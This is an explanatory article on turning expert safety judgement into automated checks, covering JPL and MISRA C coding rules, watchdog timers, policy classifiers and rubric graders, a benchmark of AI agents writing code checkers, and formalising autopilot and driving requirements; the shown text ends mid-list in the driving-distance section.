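# Encoding human safety judgement in automated checks for AI systems and safety-critical software

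## What does it mean to encode a safety judgement in an automated check?

An automated check examines an artefact or an action against a stated criterion and returns a verdict, with no person deciding the individual case. Engineers run these checks on the source code of spacecraft and cars, the manoeuvres a self-driving vehicle plans, the answers a chatbot gives and the commands an AI agent is about to execute. People can make these judgements themselves, and often still do, as when a programmer reads the code or a doctor reads the medical advice. Encoding the judgement means writing down enough of it for a machine to apply it to cases the expert will never see.

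Safety judgements are usually encoded in automated checks because there is too much code for people to review. Holzmann (2006), in *The Power of 10*, a short set of coding rules from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, observed that many large applications have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, too many to feasibly review by hand. Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025), in *Code Review as Decision-Making*, estimate that the world's roughly 28 million software developers spend 10–20% of their working time reviewing code, or at least 22 million hours a day.

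### What a reviewer does, and what a check keeps of it

Heander and her colleagues studied how reviewers think. They observed 10 developers at a multinational software company through 34 code reviews, had them think aloud, and analysed the questions they asked. The developers first oriented themselves by asking what the change was for and why it was being made now. Then they repeated a smaller cycle many times, in which they worked out how a piece of code behaved, assessed it, and decided whether to accept it, reject it, comment or find out more.

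The researchers thought this looked a lot like recognition-primed decision-making, the psychologist Gary Klein's account of how fire and military commanders choose under pressure. An experienced commander recognises a familiar kind of situation, so she knows what to expect, which cues to watch and what usually works. She imagines each likely action in turn and takes the first one that seems to succeed, rather than listing the options with their pros and cons.

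Suppose a reviewer of flight software comes to a loop that waits for a sensor to report that it is ready. She notices that the loop has no other way to exit. She interprets this in context, knowing that sensors fail in flight and that the same computer controls the thruster valves. She weighs the harm of the computer hanging with a valve open and blocks the change, relying mostly on knowledge that is not in the file.

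A check that stands in for some of this has five parts:

- the thing examined, such as a source file, a running program or a written answer;
- the criterion it has to meet;
- the decision procedure, meaning how the machine works out whether the criterion holds;
- the threshold at which a doubtful result becomes a failure;
- the action on failure, from a warning to a forced restart.

GitHub's *Constant loop condition*, a published check for Java programs, has most of these. It examines source code, and its criterion concerns loops whose exit conditions can never come true. The procedure is a query that a tool runs over the code. GitHub gives the result the severity "warning" and adds advice on how to repair the loop. Somebody therefore weighed the harm once for all Java programs, without knowing which of them would control a thruster.

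Teams tend to keep automated verdicts separate from human ones. In Gerrit, the review tool in the study by Heander and colleagues, reviewers vote from −2 to +2, and a change needs a total of +2 before anyone can merge it. Automated tools can vote too, but usually under separate labels such as "Verified" or "Formatted", so nobody will mistake a tool's pass for a colleague's approval.

### One worry in four forms

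The judgement "this loop could hang the flight computer" can become a check in at least four ways. The four below are ordered by how much interpretation they leave until the check runs, from almost none to most of it.

#### A fixed rule over code

Static analysis examines source code for faults without running it. Holzmann's second rule suits static analysis well because it requires every loop to have a fixed upper bound, and a tool must be able to prove trivially that the loop cannot exceed that bound. If the tool cannot prove this, the loop breaks the rule.

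That last condition matters most. No tool can decide for every possible program whether it will stop, so Holzmann replaces the reviewer's question with a narrower one that can always be answered, namely whether this tool can prove a limit for this loop. If the tool can't prove a limit for a harmless loop, the programmer still has to rewrite it, for instance by adding a counter. If the counter passes its limit, an assertion (a built-in test for something that should never happen) fails and the function returns an error. For a loop that should run forever, such as a scheduler that allocates processor time, Holzmann reverses the rule and requires that the tool be able to prove the loop can't end.

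Less strict rules leave some cases unclear. GitHub's *Loop with unreachable exit condition* includes an example that may run forever, depending on what another function does. Such rules also make clear mistakes. John_Gwinner_nact posted an ordinary loop that counts up to the number of months in a loan in *Why is this a problem?*, on the forum of the code analyser company Sonar. The analyser had flagged the loop as potentially infinite at the severity "Blocker", and the person who replied conceded that the rule was "pretty noisy".

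It is just as easy to construct the opposite failure, in which a bad program passes the check. *NASA has a list of 10 rules for software development*, a critical commentary on Holzmann's list, gives an example with ten nested loops, each with a limit of a billion. The program satisfies the rule because every loop has a fixed bound, but at a nanosecond per step it would take about 10<sup>81</sup> seconds to finish.

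#### A formula with parameters

A watchdog timer is a circuit that checks whether the software sends a signal at regular intervals. Tech Briefs describes one that reboots the controller if the software fails to clear the timer within a specified interval. The criterion is a single inequality, *t* ≤ *T*, where *t* is the time since the last signal and *T* is the longest gap the designers will accept.

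The timer works without anyone analysing the loop, and the ten nested loops would trip it like anything else that stops the signal. People now exercise their judgement in choosing *T*, which must be long enough to avoid restarting a healthy computer in the middle of a manoeuvre but short enough that a valve isn't left open for longer than the fuel allows. A crashed program may also keep sending signals by accident, so some watchdogs accept a signal only within a window, *T*<sub>min</sub> ≤ *t* ≤ *T*<sub>max</sub>, and treat one that comes too early as a failure too.

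Ganssle's *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* describes how the Clementine spacecraft's processor locked up on May 7, 1994, just after the craft had finished mapping the Moon. One or more thrusters fired until the fuel was almost gone and the craft was spinning at 80 revolutions per minute. The designers had programmed a timeout to stop a runaway thruster, but it ran in software on the processor that hung. The processor also had a hardware watchdog, but the project didn't use it, despite the lead software designer's objections. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect before a hardware reset worked.

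Ganssle's explanation for the loss, a few missing lines of watchdog code, is probably too simple. The cause seems to have been some kind of software crash, not necessarily an endless loop, and the software team thought a simple watchdog might not have caught it. NASA mentions only a computer problem that made a thruster use up the propellant. The Space Studies Board's *Mission Implementation*, from a review by the US National Academies, describes a craft that flew before its makers had written and tested all its software, and that suffered many computer crashes. Still, the thruster timeout is a good example of a sensible criterion whose decision procedure was in the wrong place.

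#### A written policy read by a model

A policy classifier is a model that decides whether content falls under a written safety policy. Some classifiers learn a fixed set of categories in training. Others take the policy as part of their input. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) dates to October 2025. It has no default policy, and users supply their own categories and decision thresholds. *AprielGuard* (2025) therefore had to write a policy before comparing gpt-oss-safeguard with its own classifier.

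*CourtGuard* (2026) reproduces a policy for this model. Each category lists violating content, with the label 1, and allowed content, with the label 0. One violation, for example, is to declare a dangerous activity safe without noting the risks. In the same layout, the worry about the loop might read:

- Label 1: the loop waits for something outside the program, such as a sensor or a message, with no limit on time or attempts; or it has a limit, but nothing closes the thruster valves when the loop reaches it.
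- Label 0: the loop has a limit and a safe way out; or it is meant to run forever, and an independent watchdog supervises it.

Nobody has defined "safe way out" or "independent" here. The model settles what they mean each time, which lets the policy reach cases its writer never imagined and also means that nothing has been proved about any of them. (OpenAI tuned gpt-oss-safeguard to classify text content, so the example illustrates the form and is no evidence that the model would judge flight code well.)

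The decision procedure can involve splitting a judgement into separate questions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave a small safety model called Shieldstral the full policy, one question and one social media post in each call. The policy had ten harm labels, so every post took ten calls.

#### An expert rubric applied by a model

A rubric is a list of separately scored criteria, written by experts, for judging an open-ended answer. A model grader is a language model that applies the rubric in place of a human assessor. For the loop, the thing examined could be the explanation that a programmer or a coding assistant gives of why the loop is safe:

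- names every way the loop can end, including when the sensor has failed: 3 points;
- compares the longest possible running time with the deadline: 3 points;
- says what the thrusters do if the loop reaches its limit: 4 points;
- rests the case on testing alone: minus 4 points.

The pass mark is 7 and the other criteria add up to 6, so an explanation that never mentions the thrusters must fail. The points and pass mark therefore encode the weighing of harm. But the grader has to decide what counts as "every way", and a fluent explanation of a bad loop may well score 10.

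### Getting the criterion out of the expert

People wrote checklists for each other long before they wrote them for machines. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) describes a formal procedure that Fagan developed at IBM. A team of about four, including a trained moderator, goes through the code while one member paraphrases it, covering every branch at least once. The team only looks for errors and leaves the repairs for later. Its checklists consist of narrow questions, such as whether a test checks for ON where it should check for OFF. One rule is already mechanical: if the repairs touch more than 5% of the material, the team reinspects all of it.

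Fagan drew his questions from past errors rather than from asking experts what matters. He advised teams to inspect a representative piece of code, sort the errors by type, origin and cause, and note the clues that revealed each type. These clues became the checklist, which the team then amended with experience. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1977) told each site to tailor its checklists and its criteria for reinspection to its own setting. Tian's *Software Quality Engineering* (2007) lists a later finding that most defects are found during individual preparation, contrary to Fagan's observation that readers found relatively few errors at that stage. If so, the most productive step is one person checking a text against a list of clues, which also looks like the easiest step to automate.

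The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were a much more ambitious attempt. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) define them as programs that solve problems by applying substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise. They wrote largely to contrast inflated expectations with what real projects had achieved. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, had already listed acquiring knowledge among the field's central technical issues, along with representing and using it. Acquisition turned out to be the bottleneck. According to *learning linear causal models*, "knowledge engineers" had to interview or test human experts to produce a compact version of what they understood, and some tasks had no expert to interview.

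Interviews are the obvious way to begin, but they produce general statements. A flight software engineer who is asked what makes a loop dangerous will probably say "no limit" and forget that a scheduler is meant to loop forever, because the question didn't mention one. This is to be expected if Klein is right that experts work by recognising situations, since they would think of many cues only when considering a particular case, and would never put some of them into words.

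Critiqued cases avoid part of the problem. The engineer looks at a particular loop, gives a verdict and says what would change it. For example, we might ask whether a time limit would be enough, or whether the verdict changes if the valve is already closed. Each answer adds a condition or an exception to the criterion. Heander and her colleagues used a similar method when they had developers think aloud over real reviews.

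With labelled examples, the expert supplies only verdicts, and a model either learns the pattern from them or receives a few of them alongside the case it is checking. The expert does not have to explain her reasoning, but this approach takes more cases and leaves no written criterion for anyone to dispute.

### Measuring a check against an expert

Whatever form a check takes, someone has to compare its verdicts with reference labels, which are verdicts, usually from experts, that are treated as correct. A miss is a dangerous case that the check passes, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous cases it passes. A false alarm is an acceptable case that the check flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous.

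Take 100 items that an expert and a check have both judged:

| | Check flags | Check passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Expert passes | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two agree on 90 of 100 items, but the check misses 5 of the 10 dangerous ones, a miss rate of 50%. Its precision is also 50%, and its false alarm rate is 5 in 90, or about 6%.

Cohen's kappa corrects the raw agreement for what chance would produce. Each judge flags 10% of the items. If they did so independently, they would both flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of items and both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and so would agree on 82% without any shared insight. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was achievable beyond chance:

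κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. A broken check that passed all 100 items would also agree with the expert 90% of the time, and its kappa would be 0. A jumpy one that flagged all 10 dangerous items and 10 acceptable ones besides would again agree on 90%, with a kappa of about 0.62. (All of these figures shift with how rare the danger is, and 10 dangerous items are very few to estimate anything from.)

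Kappa counts disagreements in either direction equally, so the miss rate needs reporting separately. Fagan measured its complement, which he called error detection efficiency, as the share of all errors present before an inspection that the inspection finds. For a 4,439-statement program at the insurer Aetna, he put it at 82%, a miss rate of 18%. Inspectors had found 38 errors per thousand statements and later testing found 8 more, while the acceptance test and six months of use found none. The total includes only errors that somebody eventually noticed, so the true miss rate is at least 18%.

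## Which expert rules can a machine check in source code?

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) writes flight software that often has only one chance to work. The code for a Mars landing runs once, for a few minutes, in conditions that are hard to reproduce in a test. JPL has published its coding rules, along with figures on how its programmers responded to tool warnings.

### A list short enough to check

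In *The Power of Ten*, Holzmann explained that he stopped at ten rules because most coding guidelines had well over a hundred and barely changed how developers wrote code. Some of those rules reflected little more than personal taste in white space. Worse, tools could rarely check whether a program complied. He wanted a list that programmers could remember and that was specific enough for a machine to check, and he accepted that it would be strict, even "Draconian".

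Some of Holzmann's ten rules are easy to check. A tool can find every `goto` statement (a jump to another place in the code) and count the lines in each function. Holzmann limits functions to about 60 lines so that each fits on a printed page.

Other rules exist largely to make the rest checkable. Holzmann bans recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions, although it is often good programming. Without recursion, a tool can map which functions call which and work out the most working memory they will need. He also bans function pointers, which let a program choose which function to call while it is running, because they can make it impossible for a tool to prove that there is no recursion.

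He also requires functions to contain two assertions on average. An assertion breaks the rule if a tool can prove that it will never fail, so programmers can't meet the quota with statements like `assert(true)`.

### Two of the rules in C

Suppose a program adds up the values in a linked list, where each item stores the address of the next one and the last item stores the special address `NULL`:

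```c
while (p != NULL) {
    total += p->value;
    p = p->next;
}
```

This is normally fine. But if an error elsewhere overwrites an address, so that the last item points back to the first, the loop will run forever. Nothing in these lines limits how long the list can be, so a tool can't prove a bound from them. Holzmann recommends adding an explicit one:

```c
for (n = 0; n < MAX_ITEMS && p != NULL; n++) {
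    total += p->value;
    p = p->next;
}
if (p != NULL) return ERROR;
```

The programmer fixes `MAX_ITEMS` in advance. The counter `n` starts at zero and rises by one on each pass, and nothing else in the loop changes it, so a tool can easily confirm the limit. A person still has to choose the number and decide what the rest of the program does with the error.

In its institutional standard for C, JPL (2009) adopted this rule but changed how it treats loops that should run forever. Holzmann had wanted a tool to prove that such a loop can't end. JPL allows one per task, for receiving and processing requests, if the programmer marks it with the comment `@non-terminating@`. The code alone doesn't show whether the programmer meant the loop to be endless, so the comment supplies that judgement in a form a tool can use.

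The other example concerns memory. This function records a sensor reading:

```c
void log_reading(int v) {
    struct reading *r = malloc(sizeof *r);
    r->value = v;
    add_to_log(r);
}
```

The call to `malloc` requests a new piece of memory while the program is running. If there is none left, `malloc` returns `NULL` and the next line writes to an invalid address. This will happen sooner or later if nothing releases the old readings, perhaps months into a flight. The time `malloc` takes is also hard to predict, which matters if the same computer has to fire a thruster at a particular moment. Holzmann therefore forbids such requests once the program has finished starting up. The programmer reserves a fixed area instead:

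```c
static struct reading readings[MAX_READINGS];
static int used = 0;

int log_reading(int v) {
    if (used >= MAX_READINGS) return ERROR;
    readings[used].value = v;
    used++;
    return OK;
}
```

A tool can check that a program doesn't dynamically allocate memory after start-up by looking for calls to `malloc` and related functions outside the start-up code. Under this rule, a full log no longer crashes the program, but it loses new readings. The rule doesn't cover whether to discard the oldest readings instead, so the engineers have to decide.

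Even experts make mistakes in short pieces of code. To illustrate his rule on assertions, Holzmann gave a definition of the form `(e) ? true : report(), false`. He evidently meant it to return true if the condition `e` holds, and otherwise to report the failure and return false. But C applies the comma last, so the expression always returns false, and the function in his example would always return an error. Brackets around `report(), false` would have fixed the mistake, and Rule 18 of JPL's later standard requires programmers to make the order of evaluation explicit.

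### The rules for Curiosity

The list had grown by the time the Curiosity rover landed on Mars in August 2012. Holzmann (2014) reports in *Mars Code* that a rule could enter the new standard only if it related directly to the kinds of software failure that had affected earlier missions and a tool could check it. For example, one rule forbids coordinating two tasks by making one pause for a fixed time, which requires guessing how long the other will take. According to JPL, this practice had already endangered spacecraft. The team left out matters of style, such as where to put curly brackets, because software can reformat code to suit any reader.

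Two rules apply to all code JPL writes, 31 to mission-critical flight software, and 120 to software on which people's lives depend. The rules added for this last group come from MISRA C, a standard that began in the car industry. A project must apply in writing to break a binding rule, and software experts from other parts of the laboratory decide whether to allow it.

Earlier missions had switched assertions off after testing, but the team left them on for Curiosity's flight. By default, a failed assertion put the spacecraft into a safe state in which engineers could look for the cause.

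### Colleagues and tools in one queue

Expert programmers traditionally review code by going through it together. Holzmann thought this worked very well for a few hundred lines at a time, but that reviewers found far fewer flaws after that. Curiosity's software had millions of lines. Holzmann also thought people were good at finding design flaws but much less reliable at checking whether code followed the rules.

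The Curiosity team therefore ran four static analysers over all the code every night. The tools' reports overlapped surprisingly little, which suggests that a team relying on any one of them would have missed much of what the others found. A program called Scrub, which Communications of the ACM also describes, showed the tools' warnings alongside colleagues' comments. The programmer in charge of a module had to respond to every item with "agree", "disagree" or "discuss", whether it came from a person or a tool. Each review then had a single face-to-face meeting to settle the remaining items.

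| Curiosity code reviews, 2008–2012 | |
|---|---|
| Reviews | 145 |
| Comments from colleagues | about 10,000 |
| Warnings from tools | about 30,000 |
| Items that led to a change in the code | about 84% |
| "Disagree" responses | 12.3% of items; the meeting overruled 33% of them |
| "Discuss" responses | 6.4% of items; about 60% led to a change |

The share of items that led to a change differed by less than 2% between comments and warnings. So programmers acted on the tools' warnings about as often as on their colleagues' remarks. (The breakdown doesn't quite add up. If programmers had changed the code for every item they agreed with, the total would be about 89%, so presumably some of those items ended without a change.)

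This 84% isn't the same as precision, because a change doesn't prove there was a fault. JPL's rules required programmers to rewrite code even when a warning was wrong, because many people had dismissed a warning only to realise much later that it was valid. A harmless loop rewritten because of a false warning would therefore count towards the 84%. The figures also exclude faults that both the colleagues and the tools missed.

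The team had a stronger method for finding timing errors, the model checker Spin. Curiosity's software ran 120 tasks in parallel, and some faults appear only when two tasks use the same data in a particular order. Spin searches the possible orders for one that violates a stated requirement, which may be a logical formula. Holzmann's example is an algorithm for a shared queue that its inventors had published with a four-page summary of a proof. A later attempt to formalise the proof took months and showed that both the proof and the algorithm were wrong. Leslie Lamport showed that another model checker could find the flaw in less than two days, and Holzmann's own tools do this kind of analysis in minutes.

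### What no tool can decide

*Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2022) explains why no tool can determine, for every program, whether it will ever divide by zero or write outside its own memory.

Suppose somebody has written a perfect function, `halts(P, I)`. It returns 1 if the program P eventually stops when given the input I, and 0 if P runs forever. Anyone could then write a program containing these lines:

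```c
while (halts(P, P)) {
    printf("It will stop\n");
}
printf("It will not stop\n");
```

Suppose this program runs with its own source code as P. If `halts` returns 1, the program prints the first message forever. If `halts` returns 0, the program prints the second message and stops. `halts` is wrong in both cases, so a perfect version of it can't exist.

The same goes for division by zero. If you replace any program's divisions with harmless equivalents and add a division by zero just before every point where the program ends, the new program divides by zero exactly when the old one stops. A tool that could always detect division by zero could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible. Bagnara and his colleagues point out that variations of this argument cover memory errors, numeric overflow and whether a program ever reaches a particular line.

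Better tools won't remove this limit, and it applies to language models as it does to any other program. But the argument rules out only a method that works for all programs. A tool may well answer the question for the particular program an engineer cares about.

### MISRA C and the answer "don't know"

MISRA C takes this limit into account. Its name comes from the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, and its first edition appeared in 1998, after Ford and Land Rover had each been working on house rules of their own. It has since spread to every industry that writes critical software in C, according to Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2018), in *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role*. (Two of these three authors sit on MISRA working groups.)

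The 2012 edition, with its later amendments, has 175 guidelines. Checking 17 of them requires information from outside the code, such as design documents. The other 158 are rules about the code itself, and the standard labels each one decidable or undecidable. A rule is decidable if compliance depends only on facts available before the program runs, such as the names and types of variables. Thirty-seven of the rules are undecidable because compliance depends on the values that arise or the paths the program takes while running, so no tool can always determine whether code follows them. Eleven of these 37 are mandatory, meaning that developers may never break them.

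A tool checking an undecidable rule will sometimes reach neither a yes nor a no. It can then stay silent, which leads to misses, or report a violation, which leads to false alarms. It can also issue a separate caution, so that the doubtful cases don't get mixed up with the definite ones. Bagnara and colleagues consider tools that stay silent unsuitable for safety work. They add that several tools give only yes or no answers, and so can't recognise the cases they are unable to decide. (Regulated industries demand evidence about a tool, known as tool qualification, before its output may replace a human check.)

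Under MISRA C, somebody has to investigate each case where a checker cannot determine whether the code breaks a rule. Holzmann's loop rule avoids this by counting a loop as a violation unless a checker can prove a fixed upper bound on its iterations.

Division could be handled in Holzmann's way too. For their proof, Bagnara and his colleagues replace every direct division with a call to a small function that returns 0 when the divisor is 0. A tool can easily check that the code divides nowhere else, but a person has to judge whether 0 is a safe result. For example, 0 is probably unsafe if the result is a lander's height above the ground.

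MISRA C also lets experts overrule most of its guidelines, as long as they leave a written record. Developers may break a "required" guideline if they record a formal deviation with an authorised justification. For an "advisory" guideline, they only need to document the violation. A project can even switch off an advisory guideline, for instance for third-party libraries, if it records why.

### Does a broken rule have to predict a fault?

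One way to judge a rule is to check whether code that breaks it has more faults. JPL's first condition for admitting a rule comes close to this test. *Mars Code* cites evidence that code with more assertions tends to have fewer remaining defects, although this may be because careful programmers write more assertions. If violations of a rule were unrelated to faults, enforcing it could do harm, because every rewrite could introduce a new mistake.

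However, many rules have other purposes. MISRA C is meant to improve readability, portability and maintainability as well as reliability. *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines* (2021) groups the guidelines by rationale, and only three belong to two groups. A rule that makes code easier to read might prevent a fault years later in a different part of the program.

Holzmann's ban on recursion is perhaps the clearest example of a rule that helps tools prove things about the rest of the program. The ban would help even if recursive functions had no more faults than others, so counting the faults in recursive functions would miss this benefit. A fairer test would compare how many faults the tools find in projects with and without the ban, but that is much harder to arrange.

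### How false alarms destroy trust

Even a well-founded check is useless if people stop reading its warnings. According to slides from a NASA workshop, an analyser produced 29,997 warnings on one piece of software with about 1.3 million lines, and reviewers found about 25 issues. Another slide shows a real find, a program that used a pointer on line 198 but didn't check until line 209 whether it was valid.

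That is one issue for every 1,200 warnings. The false alarm rate was only about 2.3% if we treat each line as a separate case, but the precision was below 0.1%. The true precision was probably higher, because an issue may cover several warnings and some of the other warnings may have been correct but trivial. At a minute per warning, a reviewer would need 500 hours to get through them, nearly all of it spent on code that was fine. A reviewer who has just dismissed several hundred warnings in a row will probably dismiss the next one too, even if it points to a real issue.

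Holzmann blames the bad reputation of static analysis on early analysers such as lint, whose messages were mostly invalid. For Curiosity, his team chose analysers with a reasonably low rate of false alarms. The low rate mattered because programmers would hardly have agreed to rewrite their code until every warning disappeared if they had faced 30,000 mostly spurious ones.

### Can a language model write the check?

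Writing checkers that find real faults without flagging good code takes a lot of expert work. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could write them. Each agent was a language model in a "harness", software that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands.

The benchmark has 300 tasks, each based on a repaired security flaw in open-source software, 107 of them from the Linux kernel. The agent receives the repair, the affected code before and after it, a static analyser, and some documentation and example checkers. It then has 50 minutes to write a checker for this kind of flaw, so it has to work out a general rule from a single expert's repair.

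To pass, a checker has to meet all of these conditions:

- it compiles from its source code in a clean environment;
- it flags the flaw in the old version of the program, and the warning disappears in the repaired version;
- when it scans a different version of the project more widely, at most 25% of a sample of up to ten warnings are false alarms;
- a model grader, Claude Opus 5, judges that the checker captures the cause of the flaw and isn't tailored to this one repair;
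- the same grader gives the agent at least 80 points out of 100 for how it went about the work.

The researchers compared the grader with three people with backgrounds in computer science and software development. The grader agreed with the majority of them on 556 of 600 judgements, a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Agreement was lowest, at 0.76, on whether checkers for C and C++ had captured the meaning of the flaw, which is arguably the most important judgement.

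Seven models, all released between May and August 2026, each ran in three harnesses. On average, 32% of their checkers passed. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenCode, reached 45%. Far more checkers met the simpler requirements, with 78% compiling and 74% distinguishing the flawed version from the repaired one. More than half of the checkers that could distinguish the two versions failed for some other reason. In some failed runs, the agent planned to trace a program's possible paths but wrote a checker that only matched the structure of the code and ignored the relevant locks and conditions.

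The marking scheme accounts for some of the failures. About 23% of the failed runs analysed failed mainly because of how the agent worked, and their checkers may still have been good. When the researchers dropped the requirements on how the agent worked and on finishing normally, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate in OpenCode rose from 40% to 49%. Feedback from the tools seems to matter far more. The same model passed only 13% of tasks when it could not see the results of running its checkers, and 0.3% when it had to write the checker in one go without any tools.

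Raising the limit on false alarms from 10% to 50% would have increased the average pass rate by less than one percentage point, probably because most of the successful checkers hardly ever raised an alarm. In one set of 1,940 passing checkers, 1,566 gave no warnings in the wider scan, and the grader judged that 20% of the warnings from the others were false. A lack of warnings may mean that the project has no other flaws of that kind, or that the checker is too narrow to find them. None of the conditions requires a checker to find a second known example of the flaw, so nobody knows how many it would miss.

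## Can a requirement such as "keep a safe distance" become a formula?

The coding rules from JPL and MISRA apply to the text of a program, but many safety requirements are about what a machine does over time, such as how an autopilot reacts when the pilot switches it on, or how closely one car may follow another. Engineers usually write these requirements as ordinary sentences, which somebody has to turn into logic or arithmetic before a computer can check them.

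### One sentence about an autopilot

The aircraft maker Lockheed Martin has published ten practice problems for verification tools, each with a simulated system and a list of requirements in plain English. One requirement concerns "roll hold", an autopilot mode that keeps the aircraft at a fixed sideways tilt. If the aircraft is tilted more than 30 degrees when the mode engages, the autopilot must hold a 30-degree tilt in the same direction.

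Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020), in *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, put this sentence through NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). Users write requirements in a restricted English called FRETish, which has separate fields for the mode in which a requirement applies, the condition that triggers it, the component responsible, the timing and the response. FRET translates these fields into temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at the previous step" to ordinary logic.

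With the variable names shortened, the team's first attempt was:

```
if (abs(roll) > 30 & engaged) Autopilot shall immediately
    satisfy ref = 30 * sign(roll)
```

Here `roll` is the current tilt, `abs` removes its sign, `sign` gives its direction as 1 or −1, and `ref` is the tilt the autopilot will hold. FRET's simulator showed the team that they had written something they didn't mean. An "if" in FRETish takes effect only at the moment the condition becomes true, so the autopilot could ignore the requirement one step later. They rewrote it to apply at every step. Then they realised that `engaged` concealed a mode with a beginning and an end, and that the requirement was about the beginning:

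```
in roll_hold mode Autopilot shall immediately
    satisfy abs(roll) > 30 => ref = 30 * sign(roll)
```

FRET's formula for this version, again with shorter names, is:

H((hold ∧ (first ∨ Y ¬hold)) → (|roll| > 30 → ref = 30 · sign(roll)))

H means "at every step so far", Y means "at the previous step", and "first" is true only at the start of a run. The part before the first arrow is therefore true only at the steps where roll hold has just begun.

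The model checker Kind2 then found a run of the simulated autopilot that broke the requirement. Roll hold engaged at a tilt of −90 degrees, and the autopilot set its reference to 0 instead of −30 because it used the tilt from one step earlier. The team wrote a fourth version of the requirement, in which the reference equals the previous tilt, and Kind2 proved that the autopilot satisfies it. But that version no longer limits the reference to 30 degrees, so the proof doesn't show that the autopilot respects the limit. Mavridou and her colleagues thought the simulated autopilot was probably incomplete or wrong, and they still list the requirement as violated in their results.

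*Let's speak FRETish*, a set of NASA slides by Mavridou, points out that sentences like this don't specify whether the requirement applies whenever the condition holds or only when it becomes true, or whether the response must come instantly or within some time limit. In the roll hold example, it is also unclear which moment's measurement counts. Mavridou's *Formalizing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET*, another set of slides, gives three readings of a requirement that the autopilot pull up when sensor limits are exceeded, and the simulated system satisfied none of them.

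Users of FRET can also set a requirement's timing without realising it. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET* (Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues) explains that the timing defaults to "eventually" if the user leaves it out, so an autopilot required to pull up would meet the requirement even if it did so an hour late.

Mavridou and her colleagues captured 69 of Lockheed Martin's 74 requirements and ran Kind2 on 64 of them. It proved 23, found violations of another 23 and reached no answer on 18, including all four requirements for a small neural network. In at least one case the requirements themselves were at fault. One required the autopilot to go to standby when the pilot is in control, and another required it to go to its normal state when the system is supported and the sensor data is good. Both conditions can hold at once, in which case no software could satisfy both requirements.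 Adding "and the pilot is not in control" to the second requirement removed the conflict.

Answering these questions makes a specification longer. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues describe how 14 requirements for an aircraft engine controller became 42 after they talked to experts and studied the test cases. According to *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), the industrial partner found FRET useful because "it forces you to think about the actual meaning" of the original sentences. This suggests that much of the value comes from discussing what the requirements mean, before anyone runs a check.

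FRETish now also has a field for probability, as *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes in a study of robots that help people dress. In an example from Mavridou's slides, a taxiing aircraft must keep its turns below a set angle with a probability above 0.9999. Probabilistic requirements suit components that learned their behaviour from data, because it is often unrealistic to require that such components "always" meet a condition.

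### Can a language model do the translation?

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six language models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 requirements written in ordinary English. (Newer models have since overtaken all of these.) They gave each model two worked examples and had it translate each requirement five times, which produced 450 formulas. They then judged by hand whether each formula had the right meaning. They concluded that general-purpose models are becoming good enough to help with the translation in practice, as part of a process that is only partly automatic.

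Some earlier results were much worse. Newcomb and Ochoa cite work on a related logic in which a specially trained model got 46.4% of translations right and a general model given a few examples got 2%. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) reports that a language-processing tool called Req2Spec correctly formalised 71% of 222 car software requirements at Bosch. The survey also found that language models did better on short assertions about one point in a program than on complete specifications. Still, 15 requirements are too few to establish an error rate for safety work.

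The choice of measure matters as well. Newcomb and Ochoa use pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If *c* out of *n* attempts were correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Suppose a model gets three of its five attempts right. Its pass@1 is 60%, but its pass@3 is 100%, because any three of the five must include a correct one. An engineer would still have to recognise which formula is correct, and that takes the expertise the model is supposed to save. Choosing the most common answer may not help either, since a model can misread a sentence the same way each time.

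Newcomb and Ochoa therefore had each model explain which part of the sentence each part of its formula represents. They also discuss software that draws formulas as timelines so people without training in logic can inspect them. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) adds a verification filter and a repair step to the translation. Automatic steps like these can probably catch a malformed formula more easily than a well-formed one that has the wrong meaning.

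### The distance to the car in front

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, wanted a way to check an automated car's driving decisions without waiting for accidents. They estimated that human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and thought society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this would take about 30 billion miles of driving at 30 miles per hour, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

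Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the "duty of care" in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care not to harm others. It formalises five rules:

- don't hit someone from behind;
- don't cut in recklessly;
- treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take;
- be careful where visibility is limited;
- avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

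The first rule becomes a minimum distance *d* between the front of one car and the back of the car ahead. The rear car is travelling at speed *v*<sub>r</sub> and the front car at *v*<sub>f</sub>. There are four other quantities:

- *ρ* is the rear car's response time;
- *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time;
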